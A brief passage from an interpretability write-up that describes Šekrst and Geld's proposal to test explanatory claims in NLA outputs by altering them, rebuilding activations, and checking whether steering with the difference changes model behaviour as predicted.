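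Šekrst and Geld propose that NLA outputs list identifying and explanatory claims separately, and that researchers test a sample of the explanatory ones. To test a claim, researchers would alter it and rebuild the activation from both the original and the altered version. If the two resulting vectors are the same, the reconstruction score doesn't support the claim. If they differ, researchers can add the difference to the model's activation and check whether the model's behaviour changes as the claim predicts.
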